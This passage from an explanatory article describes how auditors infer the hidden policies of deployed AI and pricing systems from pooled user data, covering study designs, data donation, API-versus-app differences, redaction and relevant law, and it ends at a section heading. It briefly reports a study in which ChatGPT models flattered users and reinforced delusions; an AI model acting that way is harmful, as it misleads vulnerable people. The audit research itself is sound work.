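# Inferring the hidden policy of a deployed AI system from pooled user observations

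## What outsiders can claim about a hidden policy

Companies rarely publish the rules their AI systems use to rank posts, set prices, score applicants or answer questions. These unpublished rules are a system's *hidden policy*, and anyone outside the company who tries to infer them is an *auditor*. Each user sees only their own results, but auditors can learn more by collecting the results of many users and analysing them together as *pooled observations*. Researchers, journalists, unions and consumer groups have tried this with Instacart's grocery prices, credit and crime scores, social media feeds and chatbots.

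### From one user to a hundred

A shopper cannot tell from a price on a screen whether other people see the same one. In September 2000, a member of the DVD Talk web forum, using the name Sindicate, watched the price of a film on Amazon rise from $23.97 to $27.97, fall to $25.97, and return to $27.97 after Sindicate ordered. Those four prices alone were consistent with a shop changing its price for everybody. Sindicate (2000), in *Amazon's sneaky price practice higher for some users*, also reported that one computer showed $27.97 while another showed $23.97, which ruled out that explanation.

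Sindicate then made two guesses at the rule in 23 minutes, first that Amazon recognised the computer by its internet address, then that prices moved with the number of visits. Over the next day other members added results. One saw the discount on a box set rise from 30% to 35% after deleting cookies, the small files that let a site recognise a returning browser, which suggested that regular customers paid more. Another deleted the cookie and saw the discount on *American Beauty* fall from 35% to 10%, then tried again and got 40%. Random discounts explain that sequence better than a penalty for loyalty does.

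*Amazon Pays a Price for Marketing Test*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that many users still believed in the loyalty penalty. Amazon (2000) replied that it had varied discounts "on a totally random basis", between 20% and 40%, on 68 titles over five days, and that it had refunded 6,896 customers an average of $3.10. Its founder, Jeff Bezos, acknowledged to CBS News that the company had not meant to tell customers about the test. If Amazon's account is true, the forum members correctly noticed that prices differed but were wrong about why. Some reports don't fit that account, however. Forum members reported discounts of 10% and 15%, below the stated range, and a University of Michigan professor told the Los Angeles Times of variable prices at least a month earlier.

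A hundred members working together could have tested the loyalty theory by each recording the title, the time, the discount and whether their browser held an Amazon cookie. A smaller average discount with the cookie would suggest a loyalty penalty, because a lottery would give about the same average with or without it.

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) proved in *The Bouncer Problem* that a lone user cannot verify the reason a service gives for its decision. They imagine a club bouncer who turns people away for their skin colour but blames something else, such as white shoes. Any single refusal could have come from an innocent rule, one that ignores skin colour, and half of all possible yes-or-no rules of that kind would have produced it. But if the bouncer admits a second person wearing white shoes, the two users can compare their results and see that the stated reason was false.

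The difficulty is that the two people must match on everything the bouncer may legitimately consider. Le Merrer and Trédan trained small neural networks on 1,000 German credit records and swapped sensitive attributes between people, leaving the rest of each record alone. The decision flipped in 0.27% of cases when they swapped sex and status, and in 4.25% when they swapped four attributes together. At those rates a tester needs between 160 and 2,555 pairs for a 99.9% chance of meeting one contradiction. (The paper gives the confidence level as 99%, for which 107 to 1,704 pairs would be enough.)

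### What a hidden policy consists of

A hidden policy is a probability distribution over outputs, given the request, the user, the context and the date:

P(output | request, user, context, date)

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) similarly defines an algorithm as a map from inputs to distributions over outputs. The output is whatever reaches the user, such as a price, a ranked list, a refusal, or a paragraph of advice. The request is what the user asked for, including the exact wording.

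"User" covers everything the service stores or infers about a person, and people often do not know what that is. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 updates to ChatGPT's memory, the notes the chatbot keeps about its users, and found that 4.64% came from users' direct commands. The system extracted the rest from conversation on its own. The policy may therefore receive quite different information about two people who believe they have told a chatbot the same things.

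Context means the circumstances of a request, such as the device, location and channel. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through two channels, the website that people use and the API that other software uses. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API. An auditor who tests only the API therefore measures a policy that is close to the one website users encounter, but not identical to it.

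The date belongs in the definition because companies keep changing their systems. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits of TikTok's recommendations after three years and found that the situation had changed significantly.

The policy is a distribution over answers, because many systems respond differently when the same request is repeated. Pitenin (2026), in *Invisible to the Machine*, asked four AI assistants to recommend cafés, restaurants and bars in Bali. Answers collected two weeks apart resembled each other about as much as answers collected on the same day. The variation was chance, but someone who checked once in each period could easily have mistaken it for a change of policy.

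Several parts of a service can carry the policy:

- the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training;
- the system prompt, the instructions that the operator gives a language model before the user's message;
- the router, software that decides which of several models answers;
- filters that block or alter requests and answers;
- ranking or pricing code, which may be ordinary software with no AI model in it;
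- company experiments, which assign users to different versions, often at random.

Pooled outputs reflect all parts of a deployed system at once. Wang, Baumann and colleagues tried to make the API behave like the website by adding publicly circulated system prompts and varying the randomness and reasoning settings. These changes shifted the API's behaviour in some cases but did not reliably close the gap with the website, and the researchers declined to attribute the gap to any one part without further evidence.

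### Four levels of claim

An auditor can make four claims of increasing strength, and each needs evidence that the weaker ones do not. The example for all four is a fictional lender's chatbot that quotes interest rates on a $10,000 loan.

**Outputs vary between users.** Ana asks a lender's chatbot for a quote and gets 9.9%. Ben asks the same question at the same minute and gets 7.9%. Two dated screenshots establish that outputs vary, but not that the lender treats Ana and Ben differently, because randomness alone could produce the same screenshots. If the chatbot quotes every customer 9.9% with probability 0.7 and 7.9% otherwise, two customers will get different quotes 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), even though the policy is identical for both. Ana can begin to check whether the quotes are random by asking again from the same account.

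**Rates differ between groups or periods.** Now 200 customers send in their quotes. The higher rate went to 60 of the 100 who asked from a phone and 35 of the 100 who asked from a laptop. If the device made no difference, a gap of more than 14 percentage points would occur less than 5% of the time, so the 25-point gap is probably real among these customers. To make this claim, the auditor must define each group clearly and count everyone in it, including those with no complaint. To extend it to all the lender's customers, the auditor must also deal with selection bias, the error that arises when the people observed differ from those the conclusion is about.

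Cen and Alur treat such an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor fixes a tolerance, say five points, presumes the true gap is no larger, and drops the presumption only if the evidence against it is strong enough. Keeping the presumption does not show that the lender treats the groups equally, because the sample may have been too small.

**A given factor affects the output.** It is tempting to conclude that the chatbot charges phone users more. Suppose, however, that the auditor also knows the customers' incomes:

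| Customers quoted the higher rate | Phone | Laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Lower income | 56 of 80 (70%) | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| Higher income | 4 of 20 (20%) | 14 of 70 (20%) |
| All | 60 of 100 (60%) | 35 of 100 (35%) |

Within each income group, the device makes no difference. Phone users got worse quotes because more of them had low incomes. This is *confounding*, in which a third factor linked to both the supposed cause and the output creates a difference that seems to come from the supposed cause. The auditor happened to know users' incomes, but there may be other confounders that nobody recorded.

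The usual remedy is to change one factor and hold the rest constant. Volunteers could toss a coin to decide which device to use. To test income, they could ask what rate a borrower earning $25,000 or $45,000 would pay, with the figure chosen at random. If the system quotes the higher rate 70% of the time at $25,000 and 20% of the time at $45,000, stated income affects the quote, at least for hypothetical questions like this.

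On platforms that learn from behaviour, holding the rest still is harder. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, set out the problem formally. Write Y for the outcome, s for an attribute that the platform can see, such as age, and b for the way the user behaves. The effect of the attribute is

E[Y | s₁, b] − E[Y | s₀, b],

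the difference in average outcome when the attribute changes and the behaviour does not. A comparison of real older and younger users instead gives

E[Y | s₁, b₁] − E[Y | s₀, b₀],

because the two groups also click on different things. The second quantity is a legitimate description of what each group receives, but it mixes the platform's response to age with its response to behaviour.

To claim to know the rule itself, an auditor needs observations where the candidate rules give different results, and then correct predictions about quotes not used to work out the rule. The randomised test found 70% at $25,000 and 20% at $45,000, which fits a cut-off at $30,000, a cut-off at $40,000 or a gradual slope. A million more quotes at the same two incomes would not distinguish between these rules, but a modest number at $35,000 would start to. This is a question of *identifiability*, which is whether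 the available kind of data, even in unlimited quantity, could tell two candidate policies apart.

Some competing explanations of a system's behavior predict the same outputs for every input. For example, the lender might have written its income rule into the system prompt or into separate pricing code, and if both produce the same quotes, no collection of quotes will show which it used. Cen and Alur note that tests of inputs and outputs cannot show what the developers intended, which matters because much of US law considers intent. Answering such questions requires *ground truth*, meaning later evidence of what the policy was, such as released code, a regulator's findings or a company's admission.

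The DVD Talk members had good evidence that prices varied between users, and almost at once they were arguing about the rule.

### The classic types of audit

The word "audit" in this field comes mainly from studies of discrimination. In the 1970s, economists at the US housing department developed field experiments to detect racial discrimination in housing. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed adapting these experiments to internet platforms and described five designs.

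| Design | What the auditor does | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Reads the program | Companies keep it secret, and behaviour depends on data as well as code |
| Noninvasive user audit | Surveys users or collects records of their normal use | Unreliable memories, unrepresentative samples, confounding |
| Scraping audit | Sends repeated automated queries | The queries do not resemble a user's, and nothing is randomised |
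| Sock-puppet audit | Runs fake accounts in place of real users | It puts false data into the platform and carries legal risk |
| Crowdsourced audit | Recruits many real people to make set requests | Cost, and the effort of recruiting |

In 1984, the US Civil Aeronautics Board imposed something like the first design on airline reservation systems by requiring them to disclose their ranking criteria on request. American Airlines had built its system, SABRE, to list its own flights ahead of better ones. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosure would work as well for modern platforms. After Reddit published part of its ranking code, expert programmers still disagreed in public about what that part did.

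They thought crowdsourcing was the most promising design, and found an informal version already running. On the site BiddingForTravel, customers of the travel agency Priceline reported their bids for hotel rooms and whether those bids had succeeded. By pooling these reports, the customers came to suspect that the "average bid" Priceline displayed as advice was false.

Twelve years later, the main choice is still between automated accounts and human participants. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising on TikTok, describes the field this way and lists low reproducibility and quickly outdated findings among the field's weaknesses.

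Real users have accounts with years of history that an auditor could not easily invent. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) paid 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste the same 13 prompts into their own accounts. They also sent the prompts to the underlying models through the API, with no history attached. When asked which companies to recommend, the models named Tesla 93% of the time through the API and 35% of the time through the real accounts. Answers to simulated users with borrowed chat histories varied less than answers to real users, while answers to simulated users with written profiles tended to vary more.

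Personalisation probably explains much of that gap, but the design cannot show how much. The real users also went through the website, and Wang, Baumann and colleagues later found that the channel alone can change results. The study was also limited to 13 prompts because participants dropped out of longer surveys, which would not be a problem with fake accounts.

An auditor using fake accounts can create two that differ in a single declared attribute, which real people never do, and can control how both behave. Morosini and colleagues ran 1,120 accounts on X after the 2024 US election, each operated by an AI agent with one of 14 invented personas, and varied the age, gender or location that the platform could see. Averaged over all personas, these attributes had almost no effect on the content shown, but they did seem to matter within particular personas, sometimes in opposite directions.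 About twice as many effects were significant as chance would produce, so any single one could well be a fluke. Statistical tests nevertheless rejected the idea that X responded in the same way for every persona, a difference between personas that the pooled average alone would not have shown.

It is uncertain whether the pattern found with the 14 personas also holds for people. In *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis*, Bodo, Helberger and colleagues (2017) argued that nobody can tell whether a sock-puppet result extends beyond the artificial accounts that produced it without a benchmark against real users. But real users are expensive to recruit in sufficient variety, and their circumstances are hard to control.

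## Ways to collect observations from users

To pool real users' results, an auditor needs a copy of what each user saw. The six main ways to collect these copies each capture a different part of the interaction.

| Route | What it records | What it misses | Cost per user | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers with screenshots | The answer to an agreed request at an agreed time | Anything not on the screen | Little or no payment, but much coordination | Mistyped requests, late or cropped images |
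| Browser extension | Pages as people use them, including unplanned requests | Phone apps, and everything before installation | Low once the software exists | Software that fails when the site changes, few installations |
| Official data export | Months or years of history | Hidden instructions, use of other services | About $5 to $20 in recent ChatGPT studies | Changing file formats, donors who give up |
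| Legal access request | In principle, all the personal data a company holds on the user | Whatever the company leaves out | As for exports, plus waiting time | Incomplete replies |
| Complaint form | Results that somebody thought were wrong | Satisfied users, and users who noticed nothing | Very low | No count of unaffected users |
| Public or shared logs | Whole conversations that users published | Private conversations, and usually who the user is | Almost nothing | Conversations that are untypical because someone chose to share them |

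Screenshots work best when the output is small and everybody makes the same request. If 200 customers of the fictional lender ask for a quote on a $10,000 loan at noon, each screenshot needs to show only the rate, time and device. Complaints submitted through a form are much weaker evidence. Forty complaints about a 9.9% rate show that the lender quotes it, but not how often, because nobody knows how many customers got the same rate and didn't complain.

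Volunteers can install a browser extension, a small program that can copy web pages automatically. *Beyond Red Teaming*, a 2023 report from the NYU Center for Social Media & Politics, says that extensions are expensive to build, that they can capture almost nothing from phones, and that fewer people take part when there are more steps. One chatbot extension from a Stanford developer had 16 users, according to the Chrome Web Store's *Chatbot Data Donation Tool* page, though it may have been meant for a small study. The browser maker Mozilla and the newsroom The Markup recruited far larger panels to study social media.

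Many services let users download an archive of their own activity, which they can then give to researchers. This is called *data donation*. The archive can include conversations from before the study began, which the study cannot have influenced.

Getting people to finish is difficult, however. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (Zhao, Magu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Keusch and colleagues of more than 900 German Facebook users. About 80% said they were willing to donate their data, but only a third of those, or roughly 27% of the whole group, succeeded. Zhao and colleagues also warn that companies design these archives to satisfy access laws and can change the format at any time, so software written to read them may stop working.

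Users can request their data under a law such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). For ChatGPT, this seems to yield much the same archive as the download button. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) asked 300 people to request their data under the GDPR and donate it. Half of the donors lived in the United States, so OpenAI evidently supplies the files outside the EU too. The researchers paid each person $5 for the conversations, $2 for a survey and up to $5 for other files, for a total of at most $3,600 before any fees.

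### What a donated conversation contains

The ChatGPT archives that Karnam and colleagues collected contain the text of both sides of each conversation, with the time, an identifier for each message and the model's name. They also include uploaded files, the user's ratings of answers, and a list of conversations the user had shared. Of the elements in the definition of a hidden policy, the archives give the auditor the output, the request and the date, but only part of the information the system had about the user and the context.

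Outsiders rarely have the operator's system prompt. Wang and colleagues relied on publicly circulated copies, which they warned could be incomplete or out of date.

The archive names a model, but companies generally do not reveal which exact version produced an answer. OpenAI also uses a router that moves some sensitive conversations to a different kind of model.

Wang and colleagues kept the network and the subscription type constant but could not rule out that the company was running experiments on its users. Two donors who received different answers on the same day might have been in different experiment groups.

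**Memory.** ChatGPT saved notes about a user by calling an internal tool, and the export recorded each call, so the archive contains traces of these notes. The traces have become less informative because OpenAI introduced a system in June 2026 that continually revises a profile of each user from past conversations (Yildirim, 2026, *AI Chatbots Are Building an ‘Algorithmic Self-Portrait’ of You*). Users can read a summary of the profile, but OpenAI acknowledges that the summary may omit things the system uses to personalise answers.

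### Studies of donated ChatGPT histories

The older memory system let researchers compare a company's published rule with its system's behaviour. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 80 of the donors in Karnam and colleagues' collection. They searched the archives for the memory tool's confirmation message and traced each one to the user message that triggered it. This gave them 2,050 notes about 65 people.

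To find out who had initiated each note, they searched the user's message for terms such as "remember", "save" and "add to memory". Only 84 notes, or 4%, followed such a request. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the search would have missed requests phrased differently, and the paper lists only English terms although most donors lived in continental Europe.

According to OpenAI's documentation, ChatGPT can save useful details without being asked, but OpenAI trains it not to save sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user requests it. GPT-4o, which Dash and colleagues used to classify the notes, labeled 7% of them, about 143, as containing data in the GDPR's most sensitive categories, which include health and religion. Even if all 84 requested notes were among them, roughly 60 sensitive notes would remain that no user had explicitly asked for. The exact number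 is uncertain because GPT-4o's labels for these categories matched human annotators' labels only 74% of the time.

The team also tried to imitate the memory system. They trained open models on about 87 examples from five users and compared the resulting notes with ChatGPT's real ones. The best model scored 0.70 on a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match. The imitation covers what a note contains but not when ChatGPT writes one, and about 91% of the messages in these conversations produced no note.

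Full histories can also show how a system changes over several years. The 300 donors gave Karnam and colleagues 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026. These contained 825,000 turns, each consisting of a user's message and the reply. From mid-2024, the share of ChatGPT's messages with humanlike language, such as "I am glad", rose from about 30% to about 60%. The share of users' messages that treated ChatGPT as human stayed between 20% and 30%.

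This suggests that the system changed more than its users did. Personal conversations with ChatGPT attract such language, but they grew too little to account for the 30-point rise. Companion-like turns increased only from 5.7% to 9.1% of the average donor's total.

A donated history becomes more useful when researchers can link it to another record. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, wanted to know how often people who take paid online surveys get a chatbot to help. They recruited through Prolific, a website that connects researchers with paid participants. The number of people shrank at every step:

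- 2,884 people met the conditions, which included using ChatGPT every week;
- 767 of them donated their ChatGPT history;
- 425 of those later donated their Prolific records as well;
- 408 had at least one usable task.

The first step kept 27% of the eligible people, about the same proportion as in the German Facebook study.

For each task, the researchers checked whether the person had sent ChatGPT a message between starting and finishing. They counted only tasks that fell between a person's first and last recorded ChatGPT messages, so that a gap in the archive would not be mistaken for a choice to work without ChatGPT. Of 712,930 submissions, 12,564 overlapped with a ChatGPT message. Based on those exchanges, a language model classified 7,100 submissions, or 1.0% of the total, as having answers that ChatGPT contributed to.

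About 68% of the 408 workers who donated data had used ChatGPT for a task at least once, but 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. In a separate survey of 2,500 Prolific workers, only 11% said they had ever used AI on a study. Some of the gap may arise because all the donors used ChatGPT weekly, but it is still a reason to prefer records to self-reports.

Unlike a chat archive, the Prolific records listed occasions when the person did not use ChatGPT, but they could not show whether the person had help from another chatbot. More than three quarters of the donors used at least one other AI service every month, and the researchers did not collect those histories.

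### WildChat and later open collections

Few researchers can publish donated histories. Karnam and colleagues, for example, will delete theirs within three years of the project's end. Most open collections therefore come from conversations that people agreed to make public or had already published.

WildChat, an early and very large example, collected conversations through a website that gave people free access to OpenAI's models in return for permission to share the logs. One version holds 4.7 million conversations from 2.6 million users, but according to Karnam and colleagues, nearly 95% of those users had only one conversation. Just 837 had at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days. Even a sample of these heavy users averaged only 2.6 turns per conversation, compared with 6.0 among the people who donated their ChatGPT histories.

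WildChat has two further limitations for an auditor. Users knew in advance that others would read their conversations, which may have changed what they asked. The website also got its answers through OpenAI's API, so the collection does not record how the ChatGPT app behaved.

Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations with ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude for *ShareChat*. Users of these services can create a public link to a conversation, and the team searched the Internet Archive, a library of saved web pages, for such links. The conversations come from the real products and preserve features such as source links. Shared pages from ChatGPT and Grok include the time of each turn and the model version, but those from Gemini include only the version, and those from Perplexity and Claude include neither.

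People also choose which conversations to share. An automated filter marked 2.9% of users' messages in ShareChat as toxic, compared with 6.05% in WildChat. We can't tell from these collections whether people are more polite on the ordinary services or less likely to share toxic conversations.

*@GrokSet* (2026) collected 182,707 threads in which users addressed the chatbot Grok in public on the social network X. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) combined ShareChat with WildChat and cautioned that the effect of the collection method cannot be separated from the effects of differences in country, model version and the format of the saved answers. If an auditor finds that two chatbots behave differently in two such collections, this does not yet show that their policies differ.

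### Why the app and the developer interface give different answers

Many audits send prompts through an API because it is cheap, easy to automate and doesn't require recruiting anyone. But the app people use can add its own system prompt, filters, memory, web search and routing. It may also use different default settings, or a different version of the model under a similar name.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) tested how ChatGPT responds to people with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. A language model played the user in 56 conversations of 20 turns, half through the API and half in the chat interface, where research assistants pasted in every message by hand. The research assistants graded each reply for behaviours such as flattery and reinforcing a delusion. The older model, GPT-4o, showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat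 interface, where it directed users to outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 behaved worse in the chat interface, but the gap was smaller.

Each combination of model and channel had only 14 conversations, and the two human graders agreed only moderately. But OpenAI had described these API versions as the models behind ChatGPT, so there was little reason to expect a large difference. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* also notes that researchers could not use software to test OpenAI's router at scale.

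Wang and colleagues ran a larger study, covering seven systems and nine standard tests between March and May 2026. The average gap between API and website results was 3.4 percentage points, but some gaps were much larger. On a test of whether a model sides with whoever is telling the story, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points better through the API. The choice of channel also reversed a ranking on a test of social bias, where GPT 5.4 Thinking beat GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lost to it on the website (90.8% to 93.9%).

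Adding the publicly circulated system prompts to the API requests made the answers about as inconsistent from one attempt to the next as the website's. Accuracy hardly changed, and the average absolute accuracy gap between the API and the website went from 6.5 to 6.4 points. The system prompt may therefore explain why the website's answers vary more, but probably not why they are less accurate.

Auditors cannot apply a general correction, because the direction of the difference depends on the model and the behaviour. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave psychological questionnaires to seven models through both channels, and the API versions scored lower on hostility. A sensible compromise is to explore many prompts through the API and then repeat the important ones in the app. The second step is slow. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 website queries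 every three hours. Some companies' terms also forbid automated use of their websites.

### What people really ask

An audit can measure a chatbot's answers accurately and still use questions that nobody asks. Marsh (2026), in *We Need Google Trends for AI*, argues that auditors therefore need data on real use before they can judge risks to society. The share of all answers that are harmful depends on two things:

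P(harmful answer) = Σ P(request) × P(harmful answer | request),

where the sum runs over all the requests people make. Testing a chatbot can estimate the second factor, but not the first. If two million people ask a question that goes wrong 1% of the time, 20,000 of them get a harmful answer. A question that always goes wrong but that only 50 people ask harms far fewer.

Marsh ran into this problem while studying chatbots and the 2024 regional elections in Germany with the non-profit AlgorithmWatch. The team did not know whether its test questions resembled voters' questions, so it asked Microsoft, Google and OpenAI how often certain election terms appeared in prompts. Microsoft supplied some counts, which rose from 2,000–4,000 election-related prompts per state in August to more than 6,000 in September. But the figures were mostly monthly, covered only particular keywords, and did not show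 what people had asked.

Companies have much better data. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025), a study by OpenAI and academic co-authors, draws on a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations. Marsh objects that the company controls the framing of such publications and that they focus on work. The proposed remedy is a public tool like Google Trends, which shows how search interest changes without exposing individual searches.

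Marsh's argument is strongest for claims about how many people a policy harms. An auditor who wants to show only that stated income affects a loan quote does not need to know how many people mention their income. Realistic wording still matters, because a chatbot may respond differently to test questions than to questions phrased the way customers talk. Donated histories are a good source of such wording, although a few hundred donors are not enough to show how common a rare question is.

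### Other people's privacy and the cost of redaction

Donated chatbot histories can include information about people who never agreed to take part. Karnam and colleagues found information about family or friends in 12.8% of turns. A donor who asks for advice about a sister's illness can consent to share the conversation, but the sister has not. *Beyond Red Teaming* argued that donating chatbot conversations is simpler than donating a social media feed, because a feed contains other people's posts. The NYU Center for Social Media & Politics saw no such social component in generative AI, but the donated histories suggest there is one.

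The safest practice is to remove private details before anything leaves the donor's device. For *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), researchers built a browser extension that exported people's conversations from Character.AI, a service where users talk to fictional characters. The 237 people who donated could read their logs and delete passages before uploading them, and all processing took place on their own computers.

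Other projects remove identifying details after the upload. The 36 students in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) sent their complete ChatGPT histories to a secure server, where software redacted them before any researcher read them. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* used a similar process for 1,252 donors from India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria, with software that replaced names, places and phone numbers. Redacting after the upload is easier for donors, but they have to trust the server with the original text. Automated redaction also makes mistakes, so Yan and colleagues used a language model to check their redacted text.

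The more information a project removes from donated data, the fewer questions researchers can use the data to answer. Zhao and colleagues describe Dona, a tool for donating messages from services such as WhatsApp. Dona keeps only details such as the time and length of each message, which are enough to study who writes more and how quickly people reply, but not to tell support from hostility.

Redaction may remove the inputs that the hidden policy uses. Suppose that the fictional lender quotes higher rates in Detroit than in Boston. If software replaces both cities with the word "LOCATION", two requests that differ only in city will look identical but have different quotes. The auditor could then wrongly conclude that the lender sets its rates at random.

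A partial solution is to replace each detail with the category the auditor needs. Software on the donor's device could change "Detroit" to "city with below-average income", which would let the auditor test for a link with local income without learning where anyone lives. But the auditor must choose the categories before collecting the data and cannot later test a factor that the software removed.

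## What the law allows and forbids

In the United States, auditors who collect data openly face little risk of prosecution, but companies can close their accounts or sue them for breaking terms of use. In the European Union, auditors have heavier privacy duties, but they and the users they work with can also demand some data from companies. EU law also gives university researchers rights that most newspapers and unions lack.

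### Asking users for their data

An auditor takes the least legal risk when users hand over their own records. The United States has no general federal privacy law that restricts such sharing. California lets residents see the personal information that a large business holds about them, and the business normally has 45 days to reply.

In the EU, Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to a free copy of the personal data a company holds on them. The company must reply within a month, or three months if the request is complex. Uber drivers have used such requests to investigate how the company manages them. Article 20 adds a right to receive data in a machine-readable file, but only data that the person provided. Regulators count records of the person's behaviour as provided data, but not the company's inferences.

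Article 15 of the GDPR covers inferences about a person. A ChatGPT user could therefore request the whole profile that the memory system keeps, whereas the app shows only a summary. The user could not obtain the system prompt this way, because instructions that apply to every user are not personal data.

Users do not have to explain why they want their data. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled for a German patient who wanted dental records to bring a claim against the dentist, a purpose unrelated to privacy. The same reasoning protects users who request their data for a study.

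In November 2025, the European Commission proposed letting companies refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person was abusing the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. A company might claim such abuse if 300 people requested their files for the same study. The researchers could answer that using the right for research is not abuse.

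The proposal is not yet law. The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and must now negotiate with the European Parliament. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) lists protecting trade secrets and weakening data protection among the results of their agreement. The existing right of access remains in force until a final law takes effect.

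Once the files arrive, the auditor becomes legally responsible for them under the GDPR. Donors must consent, and their consent must be explicit for sensitive details such as health or religion. It does not cover other people they mention, so the auditor needs another legal basis for that information, such as a legitimate interest in the research, and must add safeguards such as redaction. The Council of the EU's May 2026 draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), would confirm that research can rely on legitimate interests and can take place outside universities. Journalists can often rely on national exemptions instead.

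### Automating the collection

The main US computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), prohibits accessing a computer "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". Companies can also sue under it, but they usually must show a loss of at least $5,000. For years it was unclear whether breaking a website's terms of use made access unauthorised. If it did, an auditor who ignored a ban on automated tools might be committing a federal crime.

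The Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was allowed to use only for work. The Court held, six to three, that this was not a crime under the CFAA, because the Act covers entering parts of a computer that are off limits to the user, not misusing parts that are open to them. The Court left undecided whether a written policy alone can put part of a computer off limits.

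Two decisions of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, give auditors more specific guidance. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the court found that scraping pages that anyone can view without a login probably does not violate the CFAA. *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) concerned a company that used logins its customers had shared. According to a summary on Mondaq, a platform can withdraw permission from such a company, and continued access after a cease-and-desist letter is unauthorised. An auditor who receives such a letter should stop collecting through users' accounts until a lawyer has reviewed the letter.

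Software that runs on the volunteer's own computer may be safer. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose AI assistant can shop on a user's behalf. A lower court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant away from Amazon, but the Ninth Circuit lifted that order on 4 August 2026. The Ninth Circuit reasoned that the assistant is a tool, so the user, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon's computers (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

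That argument should also help an auditor whose browser extension works at a volunteer's request. It helps less if the auditor runs a thousand automated accounts from a university server, because then the auditor is the user. The court limited its decision to the facts before it, and the law firm ZwillGen points out that the court did not decide whether Perplexity had permission. Amazon has asked a larger panel of judges to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*.

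A 2013 directive requires EU countries to criminalise access that involves breaking a security measure. It also states that breaking terms of service should not by itself lead to criminal liability.

### Contract terms and account bans

The Ninth Circuit noted in the Perplexity case that Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms. Terms of service are now the main legal obstacle to automated audits in the United States. Although courts largely sided with hiQ on the computer-crime question, a judge later found that its scraping and use of fake profiles had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment against it in 2022.

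Collecting data without an account carries less legal risk. In 2024 Meta lost a contract claim against Bright Data, a company that sells scraped data, because the judge concluded that Meta's terms did not cover collection by people who were logged out. But logged-out collection can miss the many hidden policies that depend on a user's history, which a service usually applies only after the user logs in.

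Companies can often stop an audit without suing. In 2020 researchers at New York University's Ad Observatory released a browser extension that copied the political adverts volunteers saw on Facebook and Facebook's explanations for showing them. That October, Facebook demanded that the researchers stop. They refused, and in August 2021 Facebook disabled their accounts, which also cut off their access to its official research tools.

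Facebook said it had acted to protect privacy, in line with an order from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Two days later, an FTC official wrote to the company that the order did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research. The extension collected information about advertisers. They had not agreed to take part, but they had paid to have those adverts shown.

The German non-profit AlgorithmWatch recruited about 1,500 volunteers to install an extension that recorded their Instagram feeds. In May 2021 Facebook, which owned Instagram, told the group that the project broke its terms, and also the GDPR because feeds contain other people's posts. AlgorithmWatch closed the project in July and deleted the data. It said that Facebook had threatened "more formal engagement", which it took to mean a lawsuit. Facebook denied threatening to sue. The case suggests that the prospect of an expensive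 legal fight can end such a project, but no court ruled on either of Facebook's arguments, so it doesn't settle what the law allows.

AI companies have similar terms. Those in force in 2025 included these restrictions:

- OpenAI banned automated extraction of data or outputs, and attempts to discover the components of its models, algorithms or systems.
- Anthropic banned automated access to its consumer services, except through an API key or with permission.
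- Google banned reverse engineering its services to extract trade secrets, except where the law allows it.

OpenAI's wording could cover an attempt to work out a hidden policy even if volunteers typed every question by hand, although the clause made an exception where the law forbids such a restriction. The companies also restricted using outputs to develop competing models. An auditor who trains a *surrogate model*, which imitates a system's outputs, should therefore keep it for research and not offer it as a competing service.

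Asking people to paste questions into their own accounts, as Wang, Ho and Koyejo did, at least avoids the bans on automation.

### Using fake accounts

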